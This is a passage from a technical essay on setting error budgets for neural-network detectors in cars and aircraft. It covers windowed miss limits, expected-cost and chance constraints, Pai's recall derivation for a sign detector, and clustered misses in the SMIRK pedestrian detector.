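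The safety argument is weakest where it assumes that a neural network keeps to its error budget. For a conventional program, engineers can often prove this from running times and priorities, although *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) notes that such an analysis has to consider all combinations of jobs within a window and tends to be pessimistic. Nobody has a comparable proof that a network will miss a pedestrian in at most 2 frames out of 20. The safety argument therefore combines a proof that the car is safe if the detector keeps to the budget with a statistical estimate of how often the detector will exceed it. Separating the two is still useful because the estimate no longer needs to predict what the car does in each case.

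The proof also depends on what the controller does after it misses a deadline. In Wang and colleagues' design, it repeats its last command instead of sending zero. A braking car would then keep braking, whereas a zero command would release the brakes, so an error budget calculated for one design does not carry over to the other.

### Limits on expected cost

The remaining forms apply to many runs of a task rather than to one stream. They are common in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. A Markov decision process is the standard model of such a task. At each step an agent in some state chooses an action, and the state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and a limit on the expected total:

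E[c(0) + γc(1) + γ²c(2) + …] ≤ ξ

Here c(t) is the cost at step t, and ξ is the limit. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that this form is popular partly because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward. An algorithm can combine the two into a single quantity and maximise it. The survey also describes constraints on expected values as concerned with "averaged" safety.

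A limit on the average number of misses per drive can be met even when some drives are disastrous. Suppose that one drive in 50 contains the 10-second blackout, with its 100 misses, and the other 49 have no misses. The expected number of misses per drive is 2, so a limit of 2 is met, but the 49 clean drives don't protect the passengers in the other one. Limiting the expected value does restrict such cases a little, because by Markov's inequality the probability of at least a misses is no more than the expected number divided by a. With an expected number of 2, at most 2% of drives can have 100 or more misses, and this example reaches that maximum.

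Training can produce policies, or rules for choosing actions, that behave in this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If the expected damage may not exceed 5, an optimal policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at every step. The average damage is then exactly 5, but about a third of runs exceed 5, and one in 38 does 20 or more. If instead the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. This earns the same average reward, so the unpredictability brings no benefit in this case.

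An agent can follow the second policy only if it remembers how much damage it has already done. Castellano and colleagues therefore give it a running count of its remaining budget, which starts at 5 and drops by one with each unit of damage. For every state and action, they calculate the smallest remaining budget that is sure to be enough for the rest of the run, and the agent may take the action only if it has that much left. The calculation depends on which damaging events are possible, but not on how likely they are. This makes these minimum budgets easier to learn from few examples, provided the examples include every possible event at least once. A very rare kind of damage may be missing from the examples, which would invalidate the guarantee.

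Discounting can further weaken a limit on expected cost. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an error at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as an error at the start. A crash at the end of a journey is as bad as one at the beginning, although discounting may make sense for money.

### Limits on the probability of a large cost

A chance constraint limits how often the total cost may exceed a threshold:

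P(total cost > η) ≤ ε

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* mentions a task in which the threshold has a physical meaning.

 

This 2024 overview uses the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station or its home before the battery is empty. If the battery holds 50 kilowatt-hours, what matters is the probability that a trip needs more than 50. The car can average 40 kilowatt-hours per trip and still run out if one trip in ten needs 60.

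The chance constraint "at most 1% of drives may have more than 20 misses" rejects the detector in the 50-drive example, because 2% of its drives have 100 misses. A limit of 5% would accept it. A chance constraint doesn't measure how far a run exceeds the threshold, so 21 misses and 1,000 misses count the same. It suits cases like the battery, where all the harm occurs once a reserve runs out. If the harm keeps growing beyond the threshold, the requirement needs a second, higher threshold with a smaller allowed probability.

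Setting ε to zero gives the strictest version, in which the total may never exceed the threshold. Wachi and colleagues note that such constraints usually increase safety but reduce reward.

A limit on expected cost can also serve as a chance constraint if it is low enough. The probability that a run contains at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so an expected number of 0.01 guarantees that at most 1% of runs become unsafe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation to train robots with the more convenient expected-cost form. The guarantee is exact without discounting and slightly weaker with it. The expected-cost limit is stricter than the chance constraint it guarantees. If 1% of runs become unsafe and each stays unsafe for 100 steps, the expected number is 1, so the policy fails the expected-cost limit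 of 0.01 even though it meets the 1% limit on unsafe runs. This strictness favors safety but may rule out useful policies.

### Why a safety budget is not for spending

Many software engineers know the term "error budget" from running internet services, where it has a different purpose. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on keeping services reliable, starts from a target such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) calculates that a service with a million requests in four weeks has a budget of 1,000 errors.

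Developers may release new versions as long as some of the budget is left. Under Thurgood's policy, if a service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, all releases stop except urgent repairs and security fixes. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review. Tying releases to the budget makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of outages. When the budget is large, according to Google, developers "can take more risks", for example by testing less or releasing more often. If the budget keeps running out, the team may loosen the target.

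For a web service this is reasonable. A user whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% reliable one. Google also calculates that raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 to a service with revenue of $1 million, if all requests have equal value. Spending more than that on the improvement would waste money. Google therefore treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum.

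A safety budget has no such maximum. Nobody gains anything if the pedestrian detector uses up its allowance of missed frames. Unused misses are a margin against mistakes in the calculation, such as failing to account for a wet road or a tracker that takes longer than expected to recover. A developer who uses that margin to run a faster but less accurate network is relying on every assumption being right. Loosening the target to meet a schedule is worse still, because the vehicle needs the same distance to stop.

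Service budgets also treat errors as interchangeable. A target of 99.99% allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year, whether they come a few seconds at a time or all at once. With separate budgets for each calendar year, a service could be down for 105 minutes in a row spanning midnight on New Year's Eve. Google's chapter acknowledges that equal numbers of errors can do very different damage. If a contacts application sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers should repair it promptly, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, taking the whole service down may be appropriate.

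Google's engineers later wrote in an article for the computing association USENIX that error budgets worked well for largely stateless web services, which keep no record between requests, but that some losses must never occur. For privacy breaches and data loss, they now use "error budgets of zero" and look for hazardous conditions before anything has failed. One of their examples shows why an unspent budget is poor evidence of safety. In 2021 an automatic system at Google received wrong data about how much computing capacity an important service was using, and scheduled a cut to far below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a major outage. The pending cut used up none of the error budget during those weeks, so the budget would have given no reason to hold back a risky release.

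The release freeze is worth keeping because it commits a team in advance to stop when errors exceed a limit. For a safety requirement, the freeze should begin at the first breach, and staying within the budget should never by itself justify a riskier change.

Many systems need several of these forms at once because they can fail in several ways. A fleet of cars might need an m-in-K rule for each car's detector and a limit on crashes per hour across the fleet.

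| Form of budget | Harm it suits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on consecutive errors | Harm from one unbroken gap, with full recovery after a correct output | Errors in most outputs |
| At most m errors in any K outputs | Harm that builds up over a short time | Up to m errors at the worst moment |
| Share of windows over a limit | Mild loss of quality | A few extremely bad windows |
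| Long-run average | Harm that adds up regardless of order, such as wasted energy | Long blackouts |
| Failures per hour | Rare accidents across a fleet | Several accidents close together |
| Expected total cost | Losses that can be pooled, such as repair bills | Rare disasters |
| Probability that total cost exceeds a limit | Exhausting a fixed reserve, such as a battery | Any excess, in a small share of runs |
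| No errors at all | Irreversible harm from a single error | Nothing |

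## Calculating the error rate allowed per image

An aviation safety target limits how often a failure may happen per hour of flight, but developers test a neural network by counting the images it gets wrong. Pai converts such a target into a per-image requirement for the braking system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. He takes as given the window of 12 images, which follows from the aircraft's stopping distance. The result is a minimum recall, where recall is the share of images containing a sign in which the network finds it.

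### From a flight hour to a single sign

How often a failure may occur depends on how much harm it could do. A missing alert counts as a minor failure because the pilot is watching for signs anyway. Minor failures include those that slightly reduce safety margins or slightly increase the crew's work. US guidance allows a minor failure at most once per 1,000 flight hours on average (10⁻³ per flight hour).

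Several things can make the alert fail, and engineers divide the allowance among them with a fault tree. This diagram breaks the unwanted event down into causes until it reaches events whose probability somebody can estimate. In Pai's tree, the alert fails if the cockpit warning system, other hardware or the braking controller malfunctions. The controller malfunctions if, among other things, the sign detector gives it a wrong answer.

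Pai uses the numbers from Dmitriev and colleagues, who first assessed the system. They assumed that an average flight lasts four hours, for which the overall limit is 4 × 10⁻³, and allotted a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to missed signs. An average flight encounters two "No Entry" signs, so halving the figure gives 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but because of the halving it is easiest to read as a limit for each sign, which allows the system to fail to confirm one sign in 5,000.

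A neural network is an unusual thing to find in a fault tree. Aviation guidelines give software no failure probability and instead require a development process whose rigour matches the possible harm. A trained network is also as deterministic as any other program, since the same image always produces the same answer. Pai's case for including it is that images arrive with certain frequencies, and so wrong answers do too. If 1(x) is 1 when the network gets image x wrong and 0 when it gets it right, then

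P(wrong answer) = Σ 1(x) × P(x)

where the sum runs over all the images that the camera could deliver. The randomness lies entirely in what the camera happens to see.

### Seven misses in twelve images

Because the system needs 6 detections in 12 images to confirm a sign, it fails if there are 7 or more misses. Pai assumes that each image is a miss with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of failure is then

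P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

At a miss rate of 10%, the chance of exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Exactly 8 misses add another 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, and higher counts add almost nothing. The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, or about one sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the limit. The failure probability reaches the limit at a miss rate of about 12.4%.

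This is how a network that finds the sign in only 90% of images can support a function that has to work 99.98% of the time. The network misses 1.2 images out of 12 on average, and the function fails only when it misses at least 7. Pai's system treats each of the 12 images as a vote. Engineers get the same benefit from redundant hardware, for example when a controller acts on the majority of several sensors.

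Small changes in the miss rate have large effects on how often failures occur. Doubling the miss rate from 10% to 20% makes failures 78 times as common, and halving it to 5% makes them about 100 times rarer. If a missing alert were more dangerous and the limit were 100 times stricter, the highest allowed miss rate would fall only from 12.4% to about 6%. These effects all depend on the images being independent.

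### What the network has to achieve

Pai turns the result into ten requirements. The first two restate the limit for the whole detection function: its probability of missing a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴, so its probability of detecting one must be at least 0.9998. Another two set the confirmation rule of 6 detections or 7 misses. The rest concern the network itself. It may miss a sign in at most 10% of images, so its recall in testing must be at least 0.9.

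The network's generalisation error, the error rate over all the images it could receive in service, may not exceed 12.4%. Pai proves that this error equals the failure probability defined above if every wrong answer counts equally. Nobody can measure it directly, because a test covers only a sample of the possible images. The difference between 10% and 12.4% allows for the test slightly underestimating the error, and Pai uses half of that difference to calculate how many test images are necessary.

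The remaining requirement, that the "tolerable miss ratio" must not exceed 0.187, is harder to interpret. At a miss rate of 10%, the number of misses in 12 images has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.04. Adding the two and dividing by 12 gives 0.187. Pai describes this figure as the allowable proportion of misses in a window.

If the ratio capped misses in every window, it would allow 2 misses but not 3, although the confirmation rule tolerates 6. A network that just met the 10% requirement would exceed this cap in 11% of windows, even if its misses were independent. If the ratio limited the long-run average instead, it would be far too lenient, because a network that missed 18.7% of all images would fail to confirm 0.26% of signs, 13 times the limit. The ratio is more useful as a warning level, above which somebody should investigate what went wrong in a window. Anyone who copies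 this requirement into another project first has to decide what it limits.

### Moving the confirmation threshold

The system could require fewer or more detections to confirm a sign. The second column of the following table assumes a miss rate of 10%. The last column assumes that no sign is present and that the network wrongly detects a sign in 10% of images. All figures assume that errors are independent.

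| Detections needed out of 12 | Signs missed | Highest miss rate within the limit | Windows with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 6 million | 23.0% | 1 in 39 |
| 5 | 1 in 290,000 | 17.3% | 1 in 230 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 12.4% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,800 | 8.3% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 230 | 5.1% | 1 in 290,000 |

Each step down the table makes missed signs roughly 8 to 20 times more common and false alerts roughly 6 to 15 times rarer. With a threshold of 7 or 8, a network with a 10% miss rate no longer meets the limit. A threshold of a single detection would miss the fewest signs, but the network in the last column would then raise a false alert in 72% of windows.

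Pai leaves false alarms out of the calculation. He assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a "No Entry" sign, and he considers only taxiing with a sign present. He acknowledges that this makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be". In his fault tree, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ covers both missed signs and false alarms, but in the calculation he allots all of it to missed signs. Dividing the limit equally between the two would lower the highest permissible miss rate from 12.4% to 11.1%, so the 10% requirement would still be strict enough.

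The network would also need a requirement for false detections, much stricter than the one for misses. An aircraft meets only two signs on an average flight, but a false alert can occur at any time during taxiing. At ten images a second, ten minutes of taxiing contain 500 separate windows of 12 images. With a threshold of 6 and a false detection rate of 10%, the crew would get at least one false alert in about a quarter of ten-minute periods. To keep the chance of a false alert below 2 × 10⁻⁴ over the whole ten minutes, the false detection rate would have to be under about 2.8%. The true limit is slightly lower, because sliding windows offer more chances for a false alert than separate ones.

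A false alert during taxiing may be only a nuisance, so a looser limit could be reasonable. But the system can also brake by itself, a function that Pai excludes, and the designers would have to consider what a needless stop could cause before choosing a limit for that function.

### An earlier answer of 19 per cent

Dmitriev and colleagues had already calculated a permissible miss rate for the same system. According to Pai, they used the Poisson distribution and got 19%, with a threshold of 5 detections. That is almost twice the rate Pai allows for the same aircraft and window.

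The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur if they happen independently at a given average rate. It approximates the binomial distribution well when there are many trials and each event is rare, so it is a poor fit for twelve images with a miss rate of 19%. It overestimates the chance of large numbers of misses and gives some probability to 13 misses in 12 images. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the binomial distribution is more precise, and Pai considers their justification for the two numbers weak.

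By the binomial formula, a network with a 19% miss rate and a threshold of 5 has a 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ probability of failing to confirm a sign. This is twice the limit for one sign and matches the allotment for a whole flight before the halving. Applying the Poisson distribution directly to the same figures gives 2.5 × 10⁻³, so the original calculation must have used it in some other way.

The choice of distribution explains little of the gap between 19% and 10%. At the same threshold of 5, the binomial formula allows 17.3%. Raising the threshold to 6 lowers this to 12.4%, and Pai's safety margin then lowers it to 10%. Both calculations also assume that one miss does not make another more likely. If that assumption is wrong, it could matter far more than the difference between the two distributions.

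### The images are not independent

Pai acknowledges that the assumption is false. Successive images of a sign resemble each other, and a network without memory tends to give similar images the same answer. In his terms, the responses are identically distributed but not independent.

He still defends the requirements, arguing that the binomial model is only for setting them. To verify that the system meets them, developers have to test it on real sequences of images, with whatever dependence those contain. He also argues that random errors lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. He concludes that the requirements meet the safety limit by construction and represent the tolerable worst case.

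A simple example tests this defence. Suppose that the network misses 1% of signs in every single image, perhaps because they are faded or stand in an odd position. It misses the other 99% of signs in 9.1% of images, independently. The average miss rate is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091 = 0.10

and the network passes the recall requirement. But the system never confirms the faded signs, so it fails for at least 1% of all signs. That is 50 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

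The caution in the original allotment does not help either. With two signs per flight and four hours per flight, missing 1% of signs causes 5 × 10⁻³ failures per flight hour. This is five times the limit for the entire alert function, before counting hardware failures.

This can happen even if the network detects the faded signs in some images. If it misses each faded sign (5% of all signs) in 40% of images and every other sign in 8.4%, the average miss rate is again 10%. The chance of 7 or more misses for a faded sign is 16%, even if the misses for that sign are independent of each other. The system then fails for about 0.8% of all signs, 40 times the limit.

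Pai's defence is partly right. His first requirement is the safety limit itself, so a system that passes all ten requirements on realistic sequences is acceptable by that standard. Testing the network with the faded signs on enough separate approaches would reveal the problem. Anyone who adopts his numbers therefore also has to adopt the prohibition on using the binomial model for verification.

But the requirements meet the limit by construction only as a complete set, and only because that set includes the limit. A component's requirement should ensure that the system is safe if the component meets it. A supplier who receives only the requirement for 90% recall can deliver the network with the faded signs and fulfil the contract. The airline would then have a sign detector that fails 50 times too often, although every team had met its requirement.

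The argument about best and worst cases does not fix this problem, because a requirement derived from independent errors, which lie between the two extremes, does not protect against anything worse than independent errors. Dependence between errors can also be harmless. A network that missed exactly every tenth image would never miss more than 2 images in 12 and would never fail. Its average miss rate would still be 10%, the same as that of the network that never detects a faded sign.

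Markov's inequality shows how little the average guarantees by itself. If a network misses 1.2 images out of 12 on average, the probability of 7 or more misses can be as high as 1.2/7, or 17%. This happens if the network misses about one sign in six in exactly 7 images and finds all the others every time. To guarantee the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ without any assumption about dependence, the average miss rate would have to be at most

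(7/12) × 2 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

which is a recall of 99.988%. The network would have to be slightly more reliable than the function it serves. The whole relaxation from there to 90% comes from the assumption of independence.

Few networks could meet 99.988%, so a better remedy is to keep the 90% requirement and add one for individual signs. At a miss rate of 10%, independent misses use up 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the limit, which leaves 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for signs that the network never detects. The network may therefore miss at most about one sign in 6,700 completely. Average recall could not reveal a breach, because even ten times as many undetectable signs would change it by less than 0.2 percentage points. To find one, the developers would have to record the result of each approach to a sign separately.

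This version still assumes that the network either misses a sign in every image or misses it independently in each one. Real signs will fall in between, and finding out where requires measuring how misses cluster. Until that is done, 90% recall is best treated as the minimum for testing a network further. A network below that would probably be unsuitable, but reaching 90% does not show that the system meets its safety limit.

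### What aviation guidance asks for

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, dated March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the evidence it expects for machine learning in aircraft. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, performance metrics should conservatively estimate the probability of each kind of failure. Pai's derivation largely follows the paper's example procedure. Developers define how the component can fail, choose metrics and thresholds, and translate the metrics into failure probabilities. They add margins for the difference between test results and performance in service, then analyse how post-processing, such as the 6-of-12 rule, changes those probabilities.

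According to the paper, post-processing usually improves performance or reduces the impact of the model's failures. The 6-of-12 rule helps with signs that the network detects in most images, but it makes results worse for signs that the network misses in most images. If the network detects a sign in only 3 of 12 images, for example, the system discards all three detections.

EASA also warns that error rates estimated from test results are "quantities on average", and that applicants should take this into account. But it does not explain how to do so when a system combines several outputs of one model. Its guidance on safety assessment does not address dependence between successive images. It covers correlation only for duplicated components, where designers who install two independent items to improve reliability should check that the items' errors are uncorrelated. Pai's system seeks the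 same kind of improvement by running one network 12 times, which gives even more reason to expect shared errors than running two different networks once each. A requirement to check successive outputs for correlation would naturally extend the existing rule.

The agency concedes in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analyses is challenging and needs further investigation. It will initially accept no machine-learning component at the two highest levels of design assurance, which limits what can go wrong in the meantime. EASA (2026) reports that it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a draft of Issue 03 in June 2026. EASA says the draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. In Pai's example, a missed sign counts as minor because the pilot is paying attention,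 so the calculation for operations with no human present would have to start from a stricter limit.

One step in the procedure of Issue 02 could reveal the faded signs. In that step, applicants should study where the model's error rates are unusually high, describe the operating conditions in which this happens, and then change the system or restrict its use. For the sign detector, the developers would sort the test results by sign, lighting and viewing angle before averaging them. If the missed images all came from a few signs, the airport could repaint those signs, or the developers could exclude that airport from the system's approved use.

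## Allowing for errors that come in runs

Measurements from a pedestrian detector show that real misses cluster too, like those of the invented detector that never finds faded signs. The pedestrian detector is part of SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published SMIRK with a complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and adapted the 1-in-5 rule of Gauerhof and colleagues for it. Unlike Gauerhof's team, they also counted how often their detector broke the rule.

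### Why a miss tends to repeat

SMIRK's camera delivers 10 images a second. A pedestrian walking at 1 metre a second moves 10 centimetres between images, so consecutive images are almost the same. The network usually produces the same output for similar images, so a mistake tends to last until the picture has changed enough. Borg and colleagues kept all frames of a video sequence in the same set when they divided their images into training and validation sets, because otherwise they would have validated the network on near copies of its training images.

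Some causes of error last for many frames. In the final tests, the network missed the pedestrian in 165 (16%) of the 1,031 frames where the pedestrian touched the edge of the image, and in about 45 of the roughly 151,000 other frames with a pedestrian within 80 metres. A pedestrian who walks into view usually touches the edge for several frames in a row, so these misses fall close together.

Software that processes the network's output can also prolong an error. SMIRK passes each detection to an anomaly filter, a second network that compresses the part of the image around the detected object and then tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the object probably doesn't resemble the training data, and SMIRK does not brake for it. The filter is meant to stop SMIRK from braking for a traffic cone. But it follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a single mistaken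 rejection, which might otherwise have lasted a tenth of a second, makes SMIRK ignore the object for the rest of the encounter.

### What the SMIRK tests measured

In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, SMIRK must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame. This is looser than the original requirement from Gauerhof and colleagues because it exempts 1% of sequences and its five frames last half a second instead of a sixth of a second.

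For the final tests, the researchers used three simulated figures that had not appeared in training: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Each crossed the road or walked along it in 616 encounters. Within 80 metres, 152,186 frames showed a pedestrian. The detector and filter together missed 2,972 of them, or 1.95%. If the misses were independent, the share of windows with two or more would be

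1 − 0.9805⁵ − 5 × 0.0195 × 0.9805⁴ = 0.0037

or about 0.4%. Borg and colleagues found 3,499 such windows out of 152,090, which is 2.3%.

The following table repeats the calculation for the detector without its filter and for an earlier internal test with two other figures. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Frames missed | Windows with 2 or more misses | Expected if independent | Excess |
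|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, detector alone | 0.17% | 0.21% | 0.0029% | 73 times |
| Internal, with filter | 0.19% | 0.24% | 0.0036% | 65 times |
| Final, detector alone | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0.0019% | 69 times |
| Final, with filter | 1.95% | 2.30% | 0.37% | 6 times |

When misses are more common, independent misses also coincide more often, which lowers the largest possible excess. By Markov's inequality, misses at a rate of 1.95% can break at most 4.9% of windows, however they are arranged. That is about 13 times the independent figure, so a seventyfold excess would be impossible. The smaller excess in the last row therefore does not mean that the filter weakened the clustering.

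Clustering concentrates the same number of misses in fewer windows. At a miss rate of 1.95%, independent misses would put at least one miss in 9.4% of windows, while a few very long runs would affect only about 2%. If a single miss does harm, clustering reduces the number of harmful windows, just as an AI agent that always fails on the same few tasks leaves more of the other tasks unharmed. But a rule like 1-in-5 exists because single misses are harmless, and in that case clustering makes things worse.

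The measured runs may differ in length from those on real roads. The camera stood still during recording, so only the pedestrian moved. A car approaching at 70 kilometres an hour covers almost 2 metres between frames, which changes the picture faster and might shorten the runs. But the simulation left out bad weather, other traffic and dirt on the lens, all of which can cause long runs.

The number of windows is also odd. Borg and colleagues counted 152,395 for the detector alone, more than the number of frames with a pedestrian. A recording of n frames contains only n − 4 windows of five frames, so some windows must have joined two recordings or included frames without a pedestrian. This could not produce a seventyfold excess, but anyone who repeats the test should count windows within each encounter.

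### One per cent or three per cent

SMIRK's safety case gives two different limits for the share of windows that may contain two or more misses. The requirement allows 1%, while the results table lists the limit as 3%. The observed rate was 2.3%, so SMIRK passes only under the 3% limit. The 1% limit would have allowed about 1,500 such windows, and there were 3,499.

The first version of *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, from April 2022, contains the same two figures, so the mismatch did not arise in a late revision. RISE, the Swedish research institute that led the project, gives no limit on the introductory page of its software repository, *SMIRK*, so it is unclear which figure the team intended. A safety assessor would have to apply the requirement as worded, because a limit that appears only next to the result being tested is very little use as a test. By that standard the complete system fails,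 although the detector without the filter passes easily.

A separate requirement limits single-frame misses within 50 metres to 7%. SMIRK met it with 2,927 misses in 92,592 frames, or 3.2%, less than half the limit. (One table gives 2,972 misses for this range, but the other counts add up only with 2,927.) However, the 7% limit is too loose to support the window requirement. Even if misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would break 4.2% of windows. Keeping broken windows below 1% would require a miss rate below about 3.3% for independent misses, and lower still for clustered ones.

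### The construction worker

The filter added 2,762 misses in the final tests, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. All the added misses occurred within 50 metres. The researchers had trained the detector and the filter on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the worker probably looked too different from them.

Borg and colleagues did check children separately, calling them "the most troublesome slice of data", and showed that SMIRK missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. They published no such rate for the worker, but their counts allow an estimate. The three figures walked the same routes, so each appears in about 29,000 frames within 50 metres. SMIRK missed the worker in at least 2,546 of these, or about 9%, which is above the 7% limit. Good results for the other two figures cannot make up for this, because SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians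 irrespective of their appearance. If the broken windows are distributed in the same way as the misses, about 6% of the worker's windows failed, which is twice the looser limit.

Both figures in the internal test wore casual or business casual clothes, so the test could not have revealed the problem. The filter added only 20 misses there. The researchers also ran 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, and SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all of them, but only four involved the worker. If the filter wrongly rejected the worker in one encounter out of eleven, all four drives would still go well about two times out of three.

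### A model with memory of one frame

To set an error budget for clustered misses, engineers need a model that says how long runs last. The simplest is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends only on whether the previous frame was a miss. Let a be the chance of a miss after a detection and r the chance of a miss after a miss. Then the long-run miss rate is

p = a / (a + 1 − r)

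and an average run lasts 1/(1 − r) frames. If a and r are equal, the misses are independent. The chance of two or more misses in five frames is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − a)⁴ − 2p(1 − r)(1 − a)³ − 3p(1 − r)²(1 − a)²

The first product is the chance of no miss. The second is the chance of a single miss in the first or last frame, and the third is the chance of a single miss in one of the three middle frames.

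For SMIRK with its filter, p is 1.95% and the share of broken windows is 2.3%. Two quite different chains fit these figures equally well:

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another miss follows a miss | 42% | 89% |
| Average run | 1.7 frames | 9.5 frames |
| Runs in the final tests | about 1,700 | about 310 |
| Runs of at least 10 frames | fewer than 1 | about 115 |

This happens because a single miss breaks no window, a pair breaks four and a run of ten breaks twelve. A mixture of single misses and pairs can therefore break as many windows as a few long runs with the same number of misses. The long runs are much more dangerous for the pedestrian. SMIRK reacts when a collision is less than four seconds away, and ten missed frames use up one of those seconds, in which a car at 70 kilometres an hour travels 19 metres. Testers cannot tell from the share of broken windows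 which chain is right, so a test report should also list how long the runs were.

The tester can fit the chain just by counting. For each miss followed by another frame in the same encounter, the tester notes whether that next frame is also a miss. If there are 200 such misses and 120 of them are followed by another miss, r is 0.6. Similarly, a is the fraction of detections followed by a miss. Anyone could do this with RISE's *SMIRK Dataset*, which contains 4,928 scenarios at 10 frames a second, with the position of each moving object marked.

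The uncertainty of these estimates depends much more on the number of encounters than on the number of frames. In the chain with long runs, 100 consecutive frames give about as much information about the miss rate as 6 independent frames, and in the chain with short runs, about as much as 42. A simple way to allow for this is to draw as many encounters as the original test had, at random and with replacement, and fit the chain again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much a and r vary. All 616 encounters with the construction worker involve the same figure in the same clothes, so no analysis of them can provide evidence about workers who look different.

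Once r is known, the chain also shows how often a tracker will lose an object. A run of at least k misses begins at a given frame with probability

p(1 − r)rᵏ⁻¹

In Salay and colleagues' example, the tracker drops the stopped car after 9 misses, and the detector missed 5.2% of ordinary frames. A run of 9 misses would begin about once in 1,200 years of continuously looking at the car if misses were independent, but once in 16 minutes if half of all misses were followed by another. The 50% is an assumption, since the published figures do not include run lengths, but it is well within the range that fits SMIRK.

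### Easy and hard encounters

The chain assumes that every run has the same chance of ending at each frame. That is wrong for a pedestrian whom the network never recognises, as it would be for the faded signs. For such cases it is better to assume that a share h of encounters is hard, with a high miss rate, while the rest are easy. If B(p) is the chance of two or more misses in five frames at an independent miss rate of p, the share of broken windows is

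h × B(p_hard) + (1 − h) × B(p_easy)

when the encounters are equally long. The construction worker within 50 metres accounts for 19% of SMIRK's pedestrian frames and has a miss rate of about 9%. In the other 81%, the miss rate is about 0.3%. The formula then gives

0.19 × 0.067 + 0.81 × 0.0001 = 0.013

or 1.3% of windows. Knowing who the pedestrian was and whether he was near thus explains about half of the gap between the 0.4% that independence predicts and the 2.3% observed. The other half has to come from differences between the worker's encounters or from runs within them.

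Usually nobody knows in advance which encounters are hard. Engineers can then estimate h and the two miss rates from the number of misses in each encounter. For an encounter with k misses in n frames, the model gives the probability

C(n, k) × [h × p_hardᵏ(1 − p_hard)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − h) × p_easyᵏ(1 − p_easy)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

and standard software finds the three values that make the whole set of test results most probable. If the hard encounters turn out to have something in common, such as high-visibility clothing or low sun, the engineers have also learned what to fix.

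A quick way to choose a model is to shuffle the frames within each encounter at random and count the broken windows again. Shuffling breaks up runs but leaves the number of misses per encounter unchanged. If the number of broken windows stays about the same, a mixture of easy and hard encounters is enough. If it drops sharply, the order of the misses matters and the model needs a chain, perhaps with different values of a and r for easy and hard encounters.

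This distinction affects the choice of window. If runs are short, a longer window helps because the network will recover and still have time to detect the object. In a hard encounter, the network may never recover, however long the window is. An obstruction of a given duration spoils more frames at a higher frame rate, so a value of r measured at 10 frames per second does not apply at 30.

### A lane detector that may be wrong for 143 frames

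Engineers sometimes recognise that errors cluster and still choose a model that understates the clustering. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives requirements for a car that keeps itself in the middle of a motorway lane. A network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The car travels at 31 m/s (112 km/h). The error in its estimated position may exceed 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames, and the probability of breaking this rule must be no more than 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

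When the network finds no markings, the tracker extrapolates from earlier ones, but for no longer than 0.94 seconds. The researchers express this limit as fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection, which implies about 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, and the car travels 44 metres in that time.

From the limit of 94 frames, Shahbeigi and colleagues conclude that the network may fail to return a marking in up to 79.8% of frames. They do not print the calculation, but independence reproduces the number:

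0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

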